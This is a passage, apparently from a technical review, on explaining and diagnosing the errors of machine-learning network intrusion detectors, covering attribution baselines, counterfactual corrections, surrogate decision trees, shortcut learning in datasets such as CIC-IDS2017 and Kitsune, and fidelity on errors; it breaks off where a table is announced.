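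*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass through the network. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation for the input with its activation for the baseline. Each step in the network has a multiplier for each of its inputs, which is the change the step passes on per unit of change in that input. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the input's weight. For a nonlinear step with one input, the Rescale rule sets it to Δy/Δx, the change in the output divided by the change in the input. To find a feature's contribution to the score, DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each path from the feature to the score, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's change from the baseline.

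The flat network above computes 1 − x, replaces negative values with zero (ReLU), and subtracts the result from 1. When x goes from 0 to 2, 1 − x falls from 1 to −1, and the ReLU output falls from 1 to 0. The multipliers for these three steps are −1, 0.5 and −1. Their product is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x again gives a contribution of 1.

The methods can disagree. Suppose a detector's score is the smaller of two signals. Both are 0 in the baseline, and in the flow the first is 1 and the second is 3. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule both attribute the whole change in score to the first signal. SHAP splits it equally, because the score rises only when both signals rise above their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues thought it misleading to credit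 only one signal, and designed a second rule, RevealCancel, to bring DeepLIFT closer to Shapley values.

DeepLIFT can also give different contributions for two networks that compute the same function, because it works through their internal steps. Integrated Gradients gives the same contributions for both networks, since it uses only the gradients of the function.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only contributions of the linear form that meet three conditions, including that they add up to the score. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that Integrated Gradients is similarly unique among methods that follow a path from the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and proves new versions under other conditions. These results help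 an analyst choose a method only if the analyst has a reason to want those conditions. They also don't determine which baseline to use.

### Choosing the baseline

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines a baseline as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero, such as a black image. For an intrusion detector, the closest equivalent is ordinary benign traffic. This is a sensible baseline for examining a false alarm, because the contributions then show which features moved the score away from normal. An analyst examining a missed attack usually wants to know why the detector missed it when it caught others like it, so a detected attack of the same kind is a better baseline.

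Suppose the detector from the SHAP example scored a faster password-guessing session at 0.80 and caught it. With that session as the baseline, the combinations might score as follows.

| Values taken from the missed attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Failed logins only | 0.65 |
| Connection rate only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.20 |

The Shapley values are now −0.125 for the failed logins and −0.475 for the connection rate. The value for failed logins has changed sign because the missed attack had more of them than benign traffic but fewer than the detected attack. The connection rate now accounts for most of the difference in score. If the missed attack had run at the faster rate, its score would have been 0.65 and the detector would have caught it.

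The benign baseline made the connection rate look unimportant because a slow attack has a connection rate close to that of benign traffic, so swapping one for the other barely changes the score. When the baseline is a single benign flow, a feature with the same value in both flows gets an attribution of exactly zero. A benign baseline therefore tends to leave out the features that make an attack look benign, which is a serious weakness for explaining missed attacks.

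A detected attack makes a good baseline only if it resembles the missed one in most other respects. If it came from a different program or targeted a different server, those differences receive part of the score too. Shrikumar and colleagues sometimes averaged the contributions over several baselines, and an analyst could do the same with several detected sessions. But there are no detected sessions of the same attack type when a classifier misses every one, as Zaro's neural network did with password guessing.

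An all-zero baseline, the default in many implementations, can be a poor reference point. Developers often standardise flow features by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so an all-zero input is the average of the training data. If half of the training flows are attacks, this average represents neither benign nor malicious traffic and may not resemble any real flow.

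### Searching for the smallest correction

None of the four methods looks for a change that would correct the error. An early method for doing this with intrusion detectors came from Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*. They searched for the smallest modification of a misclassified record that makes the classifier assign the correct class. For a record x₀ with the correct class ŷ, the modified record x̂ solves

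minimise (x̂ − x₀)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x₀), subject to class(x̂) = ŷ and x_min ≤ x̂ ≤ x_max.

The matrix Q weights the change in each feature, and the bounds are the lowest and highest values in the training data. To make the problem easier to solve, Marino and colleagues replaced the condition on the class with a penalty, the cross-entropy between the correct class and the model's probabilities. The penalty is zero once the classifier labels the record correctly. The explanation is the difference x₀ − x̂, for one record or averaged over a group. The search uses gradients, so it does not work on tree ensembles.

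They tried this on NSL-KDD with a linear classifier and a neural network, which sorted test records into normal traffic, denial of service and probing with 93.6% and 95.5% accuracy. Normal connections that the models mistook for denial of service tended to have many connections to the same host and few successful logins. All of them lasted zero seconds, and correcting them usually meant increasing the duration. When the search could also change categories, it changed the network service in almost all of these records, most of which had used a service labelled "private", but did not change the protocol. The denial-of-service attacks that the models mistook for normal traffic had lower error rates and more successful logins.

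Marino and colleagues judged that these explanations matched expert knowledge but did not test them with analysts. They also did not compare the misclassified connections with normal connections that the models classified correctly. If most of those correctly classified connections also lasted zero seconds, duration alone could not explain the false alarms.

Minimizing squared distance also favors explanations that spread small changes over many features. Suppose a correction requires a total change of two standard deviations, divided in any way among four equally influential features. Changing one feature by two standard deviations gives a squared distance of 4, while changing all four by half a standard deviation gives 1, so the search changes all four. In a linear classifier with two classes, if the distance counts all features equally, the changes are proportional to the model's weights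 unless a feature reaches its bound. The explanation then has the same pattern for every missed attack, so it reveals more about the model than about the particular record.

Attackers can use almost the same calculation to find small changes that fool a classifier. Marino and colleagues' modified records were so close to the originals that the two sets overlapped on a two-dimensional plot. Such a correction may only exploit an irregularity in the model, without changing anything that distinguishes an attack from normal traffic. But it does show that the classification would change, which the Shapley values in the first example could not show.

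### Detectors with memory and anomaly detectors

The methods described so far explain a score using the features of one fixed-size input. Some detectors also carry over information from earlier traffic. In a slow password-guessing attack, such a detector might give the fifth attempt a low score because the fourth came ten minutes earlier. An attribution that varies only the features of the fifth attempt cannot assign any of the score to that gap.

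*xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses two challenges in explaining detectors of this kind. The first is that a network detector may need a long stretch of earlier traffic, and the analyst does not know in advance how much of it mattered. Explanation methods for images work with an input of fixed size, and methods for malware can consider the whole history of a program. The second is that features in network data depend on each other in complex ways, so Wei and colleagues question whether an explanation can treat features as independent or assume that neighbouring features contribute similarly. They also use the explanations to generate defence rules, because a score and the label "malicious" do not tell an operator whether to block one flow or the whole host. They say xNIDS can also help to troubleshoot detection errors.

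Anomaly detectors need another kind of explanation because they learn only from normal traffic. Many of them use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The detector raises an alert if the reconstruction error, such as the average squared difference between input and output, is too large. Because the network computes each output from all the inputs, one unusual feature can worsen the reconstruction of others, so the features with the largest errors may not be the ones that caused the alert.

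*DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead searches for a normal reference input for each anomaly and reports the most effective differences between them. Like the method of Marino and colleagues, it looks for an input that would get a different verdict, but it adapts the search to models trained without labelled attacks. Han and colleagues applied it to Kitsune's detector, to DeepLog, which analyses system logs, and to GLGV, which looks for attackers moving between machines. They then turn the explanations and experts' feedback into a simpler model that operators can edit, and one of their use cases is reducing false alarms. DeepAID is less useful for missed attacks, because it starts from an input the detector flagged as anomalous, and the detector has already classified a missed attack as normal.

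More recent work has concentrated on making explanations usable for analysts. *L-XAIDS* (Muhammad, Yow et al., 2025) combines LIME explanations of single decisions with a ranking of the ten most important features over the whole dataset. Its framework reportedly classifies attack behaviour in UNSW-NB15 with 85% accuracy, but this figure is not evidence that its explanations are correct. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework that explains alerts in a way that matches analysts' knowledge of the field. Explaining alerts can help analysts recognise false alarms, but not missed attacks, because those produce no alert.

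### Whether the error will recur

Even an accurate attribution describes only one flow. Two detectors could give the same scores to the missed password-guessing attack and to every mixture of its feature values and the baseline's. SHAP would then return the same contributions for both. Yet one detector might catch almost all other slow sessions while the other misses a third of them, because the two differ on inputs that the calculation never used. The size of a contribution also does not show how common the error is. The connection rate's contribution of −0.475 is a large effect on this score, but it could come from a combination of values that no other attack shares.

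The analyst can use the attribution to choose a group of attacks, in this case password-guessing attacks with low connection rates, and compare its miss rate with that of other attacks.

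## Comparing attributions across many errors

The analyst computes an attribution for every error, groups errors with similar attributions, and tests each group on fresh data. For example, if a detector misses 200 attacks in a test set and the same features lower the attack score for many of them, those attacks are a candidate error group, perhaps one that nobody suspected.

### From separate explanations to a group

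Attributions can be compared across errors only if they all use the same baseline and output scale. The comparison also requires attributions for correct classifications, because a feature that lowers the score just as much in detected attacks does little to explain why other attacks were missed.

SHAP attributions for missed and detected attacks will always differ somewhat, even if every miss has its own cause, because missed attacks have lower scores and so their contributions must add up to less. A blind spot becomes plausible when the same few features account for the shortfall in many missed flows.

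Averaging over all the errors can hide such a pattern. In the earlier example, 120 of the 200 missed flows were slow password guessing. Suppose each of these has the contributions calculated above against a detected session, −0.125 for the failed logins and −0.475 for the connection rate, and the other 80 are attacks on a web page that involve no logins, with contributions of −0.60 for the failed logins and 0 for the connection rate. The averages over all 200 are −0.315 and −0.285, so the two features appear to matter about equally, although in each missed flow one contributes much more than the other.

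Clustering can separate the two kinds. It treats each attribution as a point with one coordinate per feature and groups points that lie close together. Contributions are easier to cluster than raw feature values because they all have the same unit, so a byte count in the millions doesn't outweigh a login count. With the interventional version of SHAP, features that the model ignores always contribute zero, so they cannot split a cluster. However, an algorithm such as k-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, even when the errors have nothing in common.

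To test a cluster, the analyst needs a description that can also apply to correct verdicts. Selecting all attacks whose connection rate contributes less than −0.4 would be partly circular, because a large negative contribution lowers the score and so makes a miss more likely. A description based on the traffic, such as fewer than one login attempt per minute, avoids this problem.

### Average profiles of correct and wrong verdicts

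Mia, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Analyze SHAP Plots to Diagnose Misclassifications in ML-based Intrusion Detection*, tested whether a person could recognise errors by comparing a flow's attribution with group averages. They trained XGBoost on three datasets: CIC-IoT-2023, which covers attacks on internet-connected devices; NF-UQ-NIDS-v2, which has 20 types of network attack; and HIKARI-2021, which includes probing, password guessing and cryptocurrency mining. From each test set they took up to 10,000 detected attacks, 10,000 correctly classified benign flows, 1,000 false alarms and 1,000 missed attacks, and averaged the SHAP values within each group.

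When the detector flags a new flow, the analyst sees two bar charts. One overlays the flow's SHAP values on the averages for detected attacks, using that group's 20 most important features. The other does the same for false alarms. If more bars overlap in the second chart, the analyst treats the alert as false. When the detector classifies a flow as benign, the charts instead show the averages for correct benign verdicts and for missed attacks. If the charts are inconclusive, the analyst accepts any verdict to which the model assigned a probability of at least 90%.

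Mia and colleagues used a few example plots rather than a statistical test to support the claim that the groups have different explanations. They then had a graduate student in computer science judge 100 flows from each dataset without knowing the true labels. The table compares the student's results with the share of errors to which the model gave a probability below 90%.

| Dataset | False alarms the student recognised | False alarms below 90% probability | Misses the student recognised | Misses below 90% probability | Correct verdicts the student overturned |
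|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 13 of 15 | 91% | 5 of 15 | 42% | 1 of 70 |
| NF-UQ-NIDS-v2 | 11 of 15 | 80% | 9 of 15 | 79% | 2 of 70 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 6 of 18 | 70% | 12 of 12 | 83% | 0 of 70 |

The perfect result for misses on HIKARI-2021 is probably too optimistic. The model missed 0.16% of the 7,496 attacks in that test set, or 12 flows. The average profile of a miss therefore seems to have come from the same 12 flows that the student judged.

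Errors also made up 30% of the flows the student saw, far more than in the test sets. On CIC-IoT-2023, the model missed 0.51% of attacks and flagged 0.12% of benign flows, or about 32 errors per 10,000 flows with equal numbers of each. The student corrected 18 of 30 errors, which would scale to 19 of the 32. But the student overturned 1 of 70 correct verdicts, which would scale to 142 new errors among the other 9,968 flows.

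This rough calculation depends on one overturned verdict. The 95% confidence interval for 1 in 70 runs from about 0.04% to 7.7%, or from 4 to roughly 770 new errors. Pooling the three datasets gives the same rate, 3 in 210, but the datasets may not be comparable. To repair more errors than it introduces on CIC-IoT-2023, the student would have to overturn fewer than one correct verdict in about 500, and a trial with 70 correct verdicts is too small to establish that. The 19 repairs are probably an overestimate. Misses outnumber false alarms by about four to one in this test set, and the student recognised only a third of the misses. Weighting the two kinds of error by how often they occur gives about 14 repairs.

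The method looks better when the model makes many errors. On HIKARI-2021, the model flagged 14% of benign flows, and the student recognised a third of these false alarms without overturning any correct verdict. Reviewing only alerts cannot uncover missed attacks, but it is safer than reviewing everything. The student dismissed none of the 35 alerts for real attacks on CIC-IoT-2023 and 2 of 35 on NF-UQ-NIDS-v2.

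It is unclear how much the SHAP charts added. On the first two datasets, the student recognised a somewhat smaller share of errors than a rule that flags every verdict with a probability below 90%. On CIC-IoT-2023, reversing all such verdicts would correct about 16 errors per 10,000 flows and create about 93. Reversing only the alerts below 90%, which is the same as raising the alert threshold to 0.90, would remove 91% of the false alarms and lose 0.15% of the detected attacks. This fails on HIKARI-2021, where 52% of detected attacks were also below 90%. A fair test of the charts would give one group of analysts only the probabilities and another group both the probabilities and the charts.

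### Filters that review verdicts automatically

Software can make the same kind of comparison without an analyst. In *Objection!* (Fujita, Shibahara and colleagues, 2022), a second model takes the explanation of a verdict as input and flags the verdict if it looks doubtful. Its developers tested it on detectors of malicious websites and malware. Mia and colleagues describe a similar filter that Lopes, Duarte and Goldschmidt (2023) developed for intrusion detection, in which a second model learns from explanations to identify false alarms.

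Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-Effective Valuable Data Detection Based on the Reliability of Artificial Intelligence*, instead look for unusual explanations. Their feature outlier score compares a flow's SHAP values with the mean and standard deviation of the values for similar flows. For example, if failed logins contribute 0.30 on average to similar alerts, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a contribution of 0.10 is four standard deviations below the mean. Analysts with limited time can first check the verdicts with the most unusual explanations. The score uses features that analysts understand, which should also speed up their decisions.

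Kim and colleagues reported that their indicator detected errors about 114% better than the existing model on intrusion data and 95% better on malware. In *Automatic False Alarm Detection Based on XAI and Reliability Analysis*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2022) compared the feature outlier score with two newer scores on NSL-KDD. When analysts could check 10% of the records, the outlier score found about twice as many errors as the existing model, and the better of the newer scores found about 3.6 times as many.

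Errors were easy to find in that experiment because the classifier was only 80.64% accurate. It misclassified about 4,400 of 22,544 records, so even a random tenth of the records would have contained more than 400 errors. The CIC-IoT-2023 model makes only 32 errors per 10,000 flows. The most doubtful tenth of those flows would be 1,000 flows, and at least 968 of them would be correctly classified even if the tenth included every error.

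Mia and colleagues object that the earlier filters lower the detection rate, need a manually chosen outlier threshold, and have no reported measurements for missed attacks. They also say that the tests used only one dataset, though Kim and colleagues used two, one of which concerned intrusions.

An outlier score is better suited to isolated errors than to blind spots. If a detector misses thousands of slow password-guessing flows for the same reason, their explanations will resemble each other. They may also resemble the explanations of benign flows, because the detector treats the attacks as ordinary traffic. None would then look unusual. A second model could learn the pattern, but only if its training data included labelled misses of this kind.

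### Tracing faults in a forensic system

These filters don't repair the detector or identify what is wrong with it. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used attributions to look for the causes of errors. Their system, MODEXRE, uses XGBoost to classify network evidence for legal investigations. The developers train it on public and synthetic data, then freeze the model before applying it to a case. They found four faults during development, and SHAP was much more useful for some of them than for others.

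The first fault was that a flow's timestamp reveals its label in Kitsune, because the dataset joins captures from separate sessions, one per type of attack. This came to light when a model trained on only ports, addresses and timestamps reached a suspiciously high macro F1 (the unweighted mean of the per-class F1 scores) of 0.984. SHAP ranked the absolute timestamp as the most important feature, and without it the macro F1 fell to 0.662.

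SHAP showed that the model relied on the timestamp. The way the dataset was built explained why, and retraining showed how much of the score depended on it. Comparing errors alone might not have exposed the fault, because the timestamp helped the model get the right answers. As a control, Vela and Pellicer checked UNSW-NB15, which also contains absolute times, and did not find the same problem.

The second fault caused a missed attack. The model's 78 features came from CICFlowMeter, and it had a macro F1 of 0.9992 on CIC-IDS2017. The system also had to classify alerts from Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection program, but a typical Suricata alert reliably supplies only 4 of those features. The system filled in the rest with zeros, and the model classified a real alert about SSH password guessing as normal traffic.

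Counting the missing features was enough to find this cause. Vela and Pellicer trained a smaller model on five features available in real evidence: the duration, and the packets and bytes in each direction. Its macro F1 was lower, at 0.9655, but it classified the alert as malicious with a probability of 0.74. SHAP ranked incoming bytes and duration highest for this classification, but this does not explain why the larger model missed the alert. One missed alert is not enough to estimate a miss rate, but the fault is likely to be systematic because other Suricata alerts are missing most of the same features.

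They also tried marking absent features as missing instead of filling them with zeros, and retrained the model on data with simulated gaps, but this did not help. In XGBoost, each test in a tree has a default branch for missing values, and their SHAP analysis suggested that these branches favoured the normal class, the largest class.

The third fault concerned port scans. A single flow from a scan can look like a failed connection, and the evidence of a scan is how many ports or machines the same source contacts. An attribution cannot show that the model lacks a feature for this number. A specialised port-scan detector classified the SSH alert as "not a scan" with 0.9999 confidence. This was reasonable for a single flow of 500 packets, but the case made the developers realise that the system never analysed flows together.

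Three added features count the different destination ports, different destination machines, and events for each source over the previous 60 seconds. In a test with eight alerts from one source to eight ports, the port count was 1 at the first alert and 8 at the last. Five events to the same port left the count at 1. The beginning of a scan still looks harmless, because the features include only past and simultaneous events.

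With the new features, the macro F1 on Kitsune rose from 0.394 to 0.932 across seven classes. This gain may be somewhat inflated, because neighbouring events share most of their 60-second windows, so a random split can put nearly identical events in the training and test data. The benchmark's port scans also seem easy to recognise without the new features. Another of Vela and Pellicer's detectors, which used only the source and destination ports of single flows, separated scans from other Kitsune traffic with a macro F1 of 0.9997.

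### A capture in which every event raised an alarm

One of the new features later contributed to false alarms. Vela and Pellicer ran the system on 16 seconds of traffic from their own computer. It classified all 111 events as malicious, 84 as password guessing and 27 as port scans. They inspected the traffic by hand, found complete web connections and concluded that it was legitimate. The events came from one short capture, so they count as a single failed session, but the 100% error rate strongly suggests a shared cause.

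Vela and Pellicer name three causes:

- The model used a raw count of events in the 60-second window without adjusting for how long the capture lasted. They say that it therefore confused a host that was active during a short capture with a sustained attack.
- The list of attack categories merged reconnaissance with port scanning and had no separate category for horizontal sweeps, in which an attacker looks for the same service on many machines.
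- The training program had always used the column that separates normal from malicious traffic and ignored the column with the type of attack. The model had never learned to distinguish one attack from another.

They credit SHAP with revealing all three causes, but it can only have shown the first directly. The event count is a feature, so SHAP can assign it a large contribution to the false alarms. The missing category and the unused label column are not features, so SHAP cannot assign them contributions. SHAP may have prompted the search, but confirming these two causes required inspecting the category list and the training program. The fault was visible in a later model from the same program, because the file describing that model had an empty field for the class names.

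The attributions of correct detections could have provided an earlier warning. In one correctly classified port scan, the event count raised the port-scan score while the number of different ports lowered it, even though contact with many ports is the defining sign of a scan. Vela and Pellicer considered the pattern consistent with a host making many brief connections. A comparison with the false alarms might have shown that the event count was driving both the correct detections and the false alarms.

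Two of the proposed causes do not fully explain the alarms. A shorter capture can only reduce a raw count of events, so the 16-second length alone cannot have made the computer look busier. It is also not obvious why a model that learned only "normal" and "malicious" would classify web browsing as malicious. Such a model could not have produced the labels "password guessing" and "port scan" by itself, and Vela and Pellicer do not explain where those labels came from.

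They corrected all three faults by adding the event rate per second as a seventh feature, restoring reconnaissance and other missing categories, and training the new model on 18 categories from CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. On the same capture, the new model classified about 87% of events as normal. It labelled a scanning host's activity as reconnaissance, with an average probability of 0.97. SHAP ranked the number of different destination machines highest for these verdicts, although that feature had barely mattered before the repair.

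A scanning host contradicts the earlier conclusion that the capture was legitimate. If the computer really was scanning other machines, some of the original 111 alarms were correct, and the manual inspection missed this. If it was not, the repaired model is still raising false alarms, with high confidence. Either way, the false-alarm rate on this capture probably fell considerably, because most of the traffic was ordinary web connections.

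Vela and Pellicer made the corrections together, so the result does not show which one was responsible. Another of their models could have isolated the effect of the third correction. It had the same seven features and 242,361 training events as the repaired model, but learned only to separate normal from malicious traffic. They report no result for it on the capture. On the benchmark data, it was 99.69% accurate and had a macro F1 of 0.9932, compared with 0.6214 for the repaired model, which has 18 categories. The repaired model's lower score does not mean it is a worse detector, since naming the type of attack is harder than recognising that there is one.

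A before-and-after comparison on one capture is also weak evidence about other networks. Fresh captures from several computers, some with known scans and some without, would show whether the false-alarm rate has really fallen and whether the detector still catches attacks. Vela and Pellicer added automated tests that fail if a later version brings back the timestamp, the faulty handling of past events or the two-class training. These tests can prevent known faults from returning, but they can't reveal new ones.

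### Recurring misses in phishing detection

A study of phishing emails shows how an analyst can get from repeated misses to a suspected cause, although its classifiers read words instead of the flow features used in intrusion detection. The study, *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned three language models to label emails as spam or legitimate. The best, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on three collections of emails, reached an F1 of 0.913 on test emails from the same collections.

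This model's main weakness was accepting professionally formatted newsletters and technical discussions that the test data labelled as spam. The researchers examined SHAP values for representative examples. In a SearchSecurity newsletter, phrases such as "Industry News" pushed the verdict towards legitimate and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". The researchers concluded that the model had learned to associate a formal, professional style with legitimate email, probably from the corporate messages in its training data.

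Bobe and colleagues selected and read these explanations by hand. They suggest that software could combine SHAP values from thousands of failures and rank the features that contribute most often to errors, but they did not try this. Like the averages in the password-guessing example, such a ranking could mix errors with different causes. It would also need a comparison with correct verdicts, since "Industry News" may push the verdict just as strongly towards "legitimate" in emails that are legitimate.

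Label errors are another problem. The researchers found obvious scams labelled as legitimate, including a message that began like the "Nigerian prince" fraud. Conversely, a newsletter about computer security that was labelled as spam may be legitimate, in which case the model classified it correctly. To estimate how common label errors were, the researchers used their best model to flag every email that it classified differently from the label with more than 91% confidence. It flagged 9,834 of 54,743 emails, or 18%.

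They describe these as potential errors that people still need to check. A model with a blind spot can be wrong with high confidence about a whole group of emails, and an audit that uses the same model would count the model's mistakes as bad labels. People who cannot see the model's predictions should therefore relabel a sample of the emails. With reliable labels, the researchers could test the suspected blind spot directly by comparing the miss rate for spam in a professional style with the rate for other spam.

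## Finding shortcuts with surrogate models and data checks

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the attack, such as the timestamp that revealed the labels in Kitsune. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test flows, so the same shortcut works on both and raises both scores. It can stop working on traffic from another network, and the detector may then miss every attack it recognised only by the shortcut.

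Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, found several shortcuts in nPrintML, a detector with 4,480 features, one for each possible header bit in a flow's first five packets, set to −1 if the bit is absent. Trained on CIC-IDS2017, it reached an F1 of 0.999. It separated benign traffic from attacks mainly by a few bits of the time-to-live field, a counter that the sending machine sets and each router lowers by one. The benign traffic there came from inside the monitored network and the attacks from outside. Most attacks came from a Linux machine that started the counter at 64, and the distributed denial-of-service attacks came from a Windows machine that started it at 128. The field therefore revealed which machine had sent a packet, which was enough to guess the label.

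Deleting this field did not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed the most prominent features and retrained the detector until only bits from the TCP options field remained, and the F1 was still 0.990. With thousands of features and only a few attacking machines, the detector could nearly always find another bit that revealed the label.

They then tried the original detector on traffic from a university campus, where it recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of 1,366 port scans. This failure alone does not prove that the time-to-live field was responsible, because a campus network differs from a test network in many ways. They found a more specific reason for the missed port scans in the packets. In the version of CIC-IDS2017 prepared by nPrint's developers, most scans consisted of a single packet, and the detector recognised them by the absence of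 a second one. Most campus scans included a second packet, which reset the connection.

### Building a surrogate tree with TRUSTEE

Jacobs and colleagues found these patterns with TRUSTEE, a program that builds a surrogate decision tree for any classifier that accepts queries. It needs the classifier and a dataset, preferably the training data. The numbers below are their recommended starting values.

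1. Query the classifier on every flow and use its answers as labels in place of the true ones.
2. Draw a random 30% of the data and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training part with CART, a standard algorithm that chooses one split at a time.
4. Find the flows in the test part on which the tree and the classifier disagree, and add them to the data again with the classifier's answers. Later trees are then more likely to see these flows.
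5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.
6. Rank the branches of this tree by the number of flows they classify, and prune all but the top ten.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are ten pruned trees, and return the one that agrees most often with the others.

For classifiers, TRUSTEE measures fidelity as the F1 between the tree's answers and the classifier's, rather than as the simple share of matching answers.

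The correction in step 4 matters mostly for complicated classifiers. On a random forest trained to recognise the attacks in CIC-IDS2017, it made the tree about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2–3%, but it made no difference when a tree with a few dozen nodes was enough. Step 7 guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the program 50 times without this step, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of flows.

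Pruning makes the tree readable. The unpruned tree for the random forest had 899 nodes, and keeping only its top three branches reduced it to a diagram that fits on part of a page. The user can ask for more branches, but a new run draws new random samples and may produce a different tree.

TRUSTEE also produces a trust report, which contains the pruned tree, the number of flows on each branch, and the distribution of values for the tree's features. The report also shows what happens when the user deletes the most important features and retrains the classifier. If the accuracy hardly falls, the data probably contain many patterns that can replace each other, as with nPrintML. If a handful of features is enough to classify nearly everything, the classifier may have learned a shortcut, or the task may simply be easy. Telling these apart requires knowing the protocols and how the dataset's creators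 recorded the traffic. A confirmed shortcut is a reason to distrust the classifier, but Jacobs and colleagues stress that finding none does not show that it is trustworthy.

### Testing the tree on altered traffic

A surrogate tree can match a classifier's answers without using the same features. For example, one neural network distinguishes VPN traffic from other traffic using 784 bytes from each session. TRUSTEE matched its answers perfectly with a tree of three splits, each on one byte near the start of the input.

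These bytes had little to do with VPNs. About 90% of the VPN samples lacked an Ethernet header, the block of addresses that precedes a packet on a local network, while all the other samples had one. The same position therefore held different fields in the two classes from byte 40 onwards. Byte 49 was the IP protocol number (usually 6 or 17) in most VPN samples and part of a network card's address in all other samples. The tree's first split tested whether this byte was at most 17.

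To check the tree, Jacobs and colleagues changed all three bytes in the VPN samples to values typical of other traffic. If the network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified every VPN sample, but its F1 stayed at 0.955. The network could use many other bytes in the header that identified the class equally well.

The researchers then altered ranges of bytes. Changing bytes 32 to 63 lowered the F1 to 0.856, and changing the first 64 bytes lowered it to 0.734. Changing the first 128 bytes lowered it to 0.398, which they compare to flipping a coin. The tree had identified the right region of the input but not the bytes on which the network's classification depended. Some of the drop may have occurred because random headers produce inputs unlike any in the training data.

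The random forest had a similar gap between tree and classifier. The tree identified Heartbleed attacks, which make a server send back part of its memory, by the length of the server's longest packet, a reasonable sign of leaked memory. When Jacobs and colleagues deleted this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. The packet captures showed that these times were very long because the attacker had never closed the connection between requests.

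They generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection once the server had leaked data. The forest's F1 on this class fell from 1.000 to 0, although the original score was weak evidence because the test data contained as few as three Heartbleed flows. The longest server packets were about as long as before, so the tree's first split would probably have recognised the new attacks. Despite its fidelity of 0.99 on the original dataset, the tree was therefore probably wrong about how the forest would classify a small variation of the attack.

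The surrogate tree suggested that Kitsune's anomaly detector recognised the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, mainly by the number of packets in a time window. The attack trace contained a flood of address requests that raised traffic to about six times its normal rate. When Jacobs and colleagues spread these requests out, the anomaly scores fell into the range of benign traffic, which supported the tree's explanation. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), by Arp, Quiring and colleagues, had already criticised this use of Kitsune. According to Jacobs and colleagues, that paper showed that a simple boxplot method detects the attack about as well as Kitsune does, and that real traces are unlikely to contain such a large difference in traffic volume.

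All these classifiers date from 2022 or earlier. Jacobs and colleagues could study only the few with public code and data, and they warn against treating them as representative. Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of … IoT Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, later ran TRUSTEE and SHAP, a feature-attribution method, on several detectors for internet-connected devices. The explanations conflicted for most of the detectors, and some detectors were more prone than others to learning artefacts of the training data. A conflict does not show which method is wrong, and both may be right about different flows, because SHAP explains single verdicts while TRUSTEE describes the classifier as a whole.

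### Fidelity on the errors

Suppose a detector misclassifies 100 of 10,000 flows, and a surrogate tree has a fidelity of 99%. The tree then disagrees with the detector on 100 flows, and these could be the same 100 that the detector got wrong. With only two classes, the tree would then classify all 10,000 flows correctly, which would make it useless for explaining the detector's errors.

More generally, if the classifier's error rate is e and the surrogate disagrees with it on a share d of all flows, then

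fidelity on the errors ≥ 1 − d/e,

and there is no guarantee at all when d is as large as e. A surrogate with 99% fidelity must reproduce at least 80% of the errors of a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time. For a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, it may reproduce none. High overall fidelity is therefore least informative for the most accurate detectors.

*UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) looks for unusual traffic with 100 anomaly detectors, then refines the results with a random forest. A decision tree imitates the forest, and Alzubi and Stahl suggest using the tree's rules to find blind spots. They report that the tree's fidelity to the forest is above 99% on both CIC-IDS2017 and NSL-KDD. However, they give only overall agreement, not a separate figure for the forest's errors, and they do not specify which flows they used to measure it.

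How many of the forest's errors the tree reproduced depends heavily on which flows were used to measure fidelity. Alzubi and Stahl tested the forest separately on flows that the anomaly detectors had misclassified, and it was 93.9% accurate on those from CIC-IDS2017 and 74.0% accurate on those from NSL-KDD. If they measured fidelity on the same flows, the tree must have reproduced at least 84% of the forest's errors on CIC-IDS2017 and 96% on NSL-KDD, but it may have reproduced none if they used data where the forest was wrong less than 1% of the time. Fidelity is also a poor measure of how closely the tree matches the forest on rare attacks. The forest's training data included only eight infiltration flows and one SQL injection flow from CIC-IDS2017, and a tree could disagree with the forest on every such flow without visibly changing fidelity.

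Fu's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods*, breaks fidelity down by type of traffic. It studies a neural network that monitors a car's internal network and classifies windows of 64 consecutive messages. TRUSTEE's pruned tree had a single split, which labelled a window as an attack if two messages with the same identifier, on the same part of the network, arrived within 3.41 milliseconds of each other. On 10,000 test windows, this rule agreed with the neural network 96.1% of the time, slightly more often than the full 95-node tree did.

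Much of this agreement came from benign classifications. The neural network labeled 89% of the windows as benign, so a tree that never raised an alert would have had a fidelity of 89%. The table shows how many of the network's 1,096 alerts the two trees reproduced.

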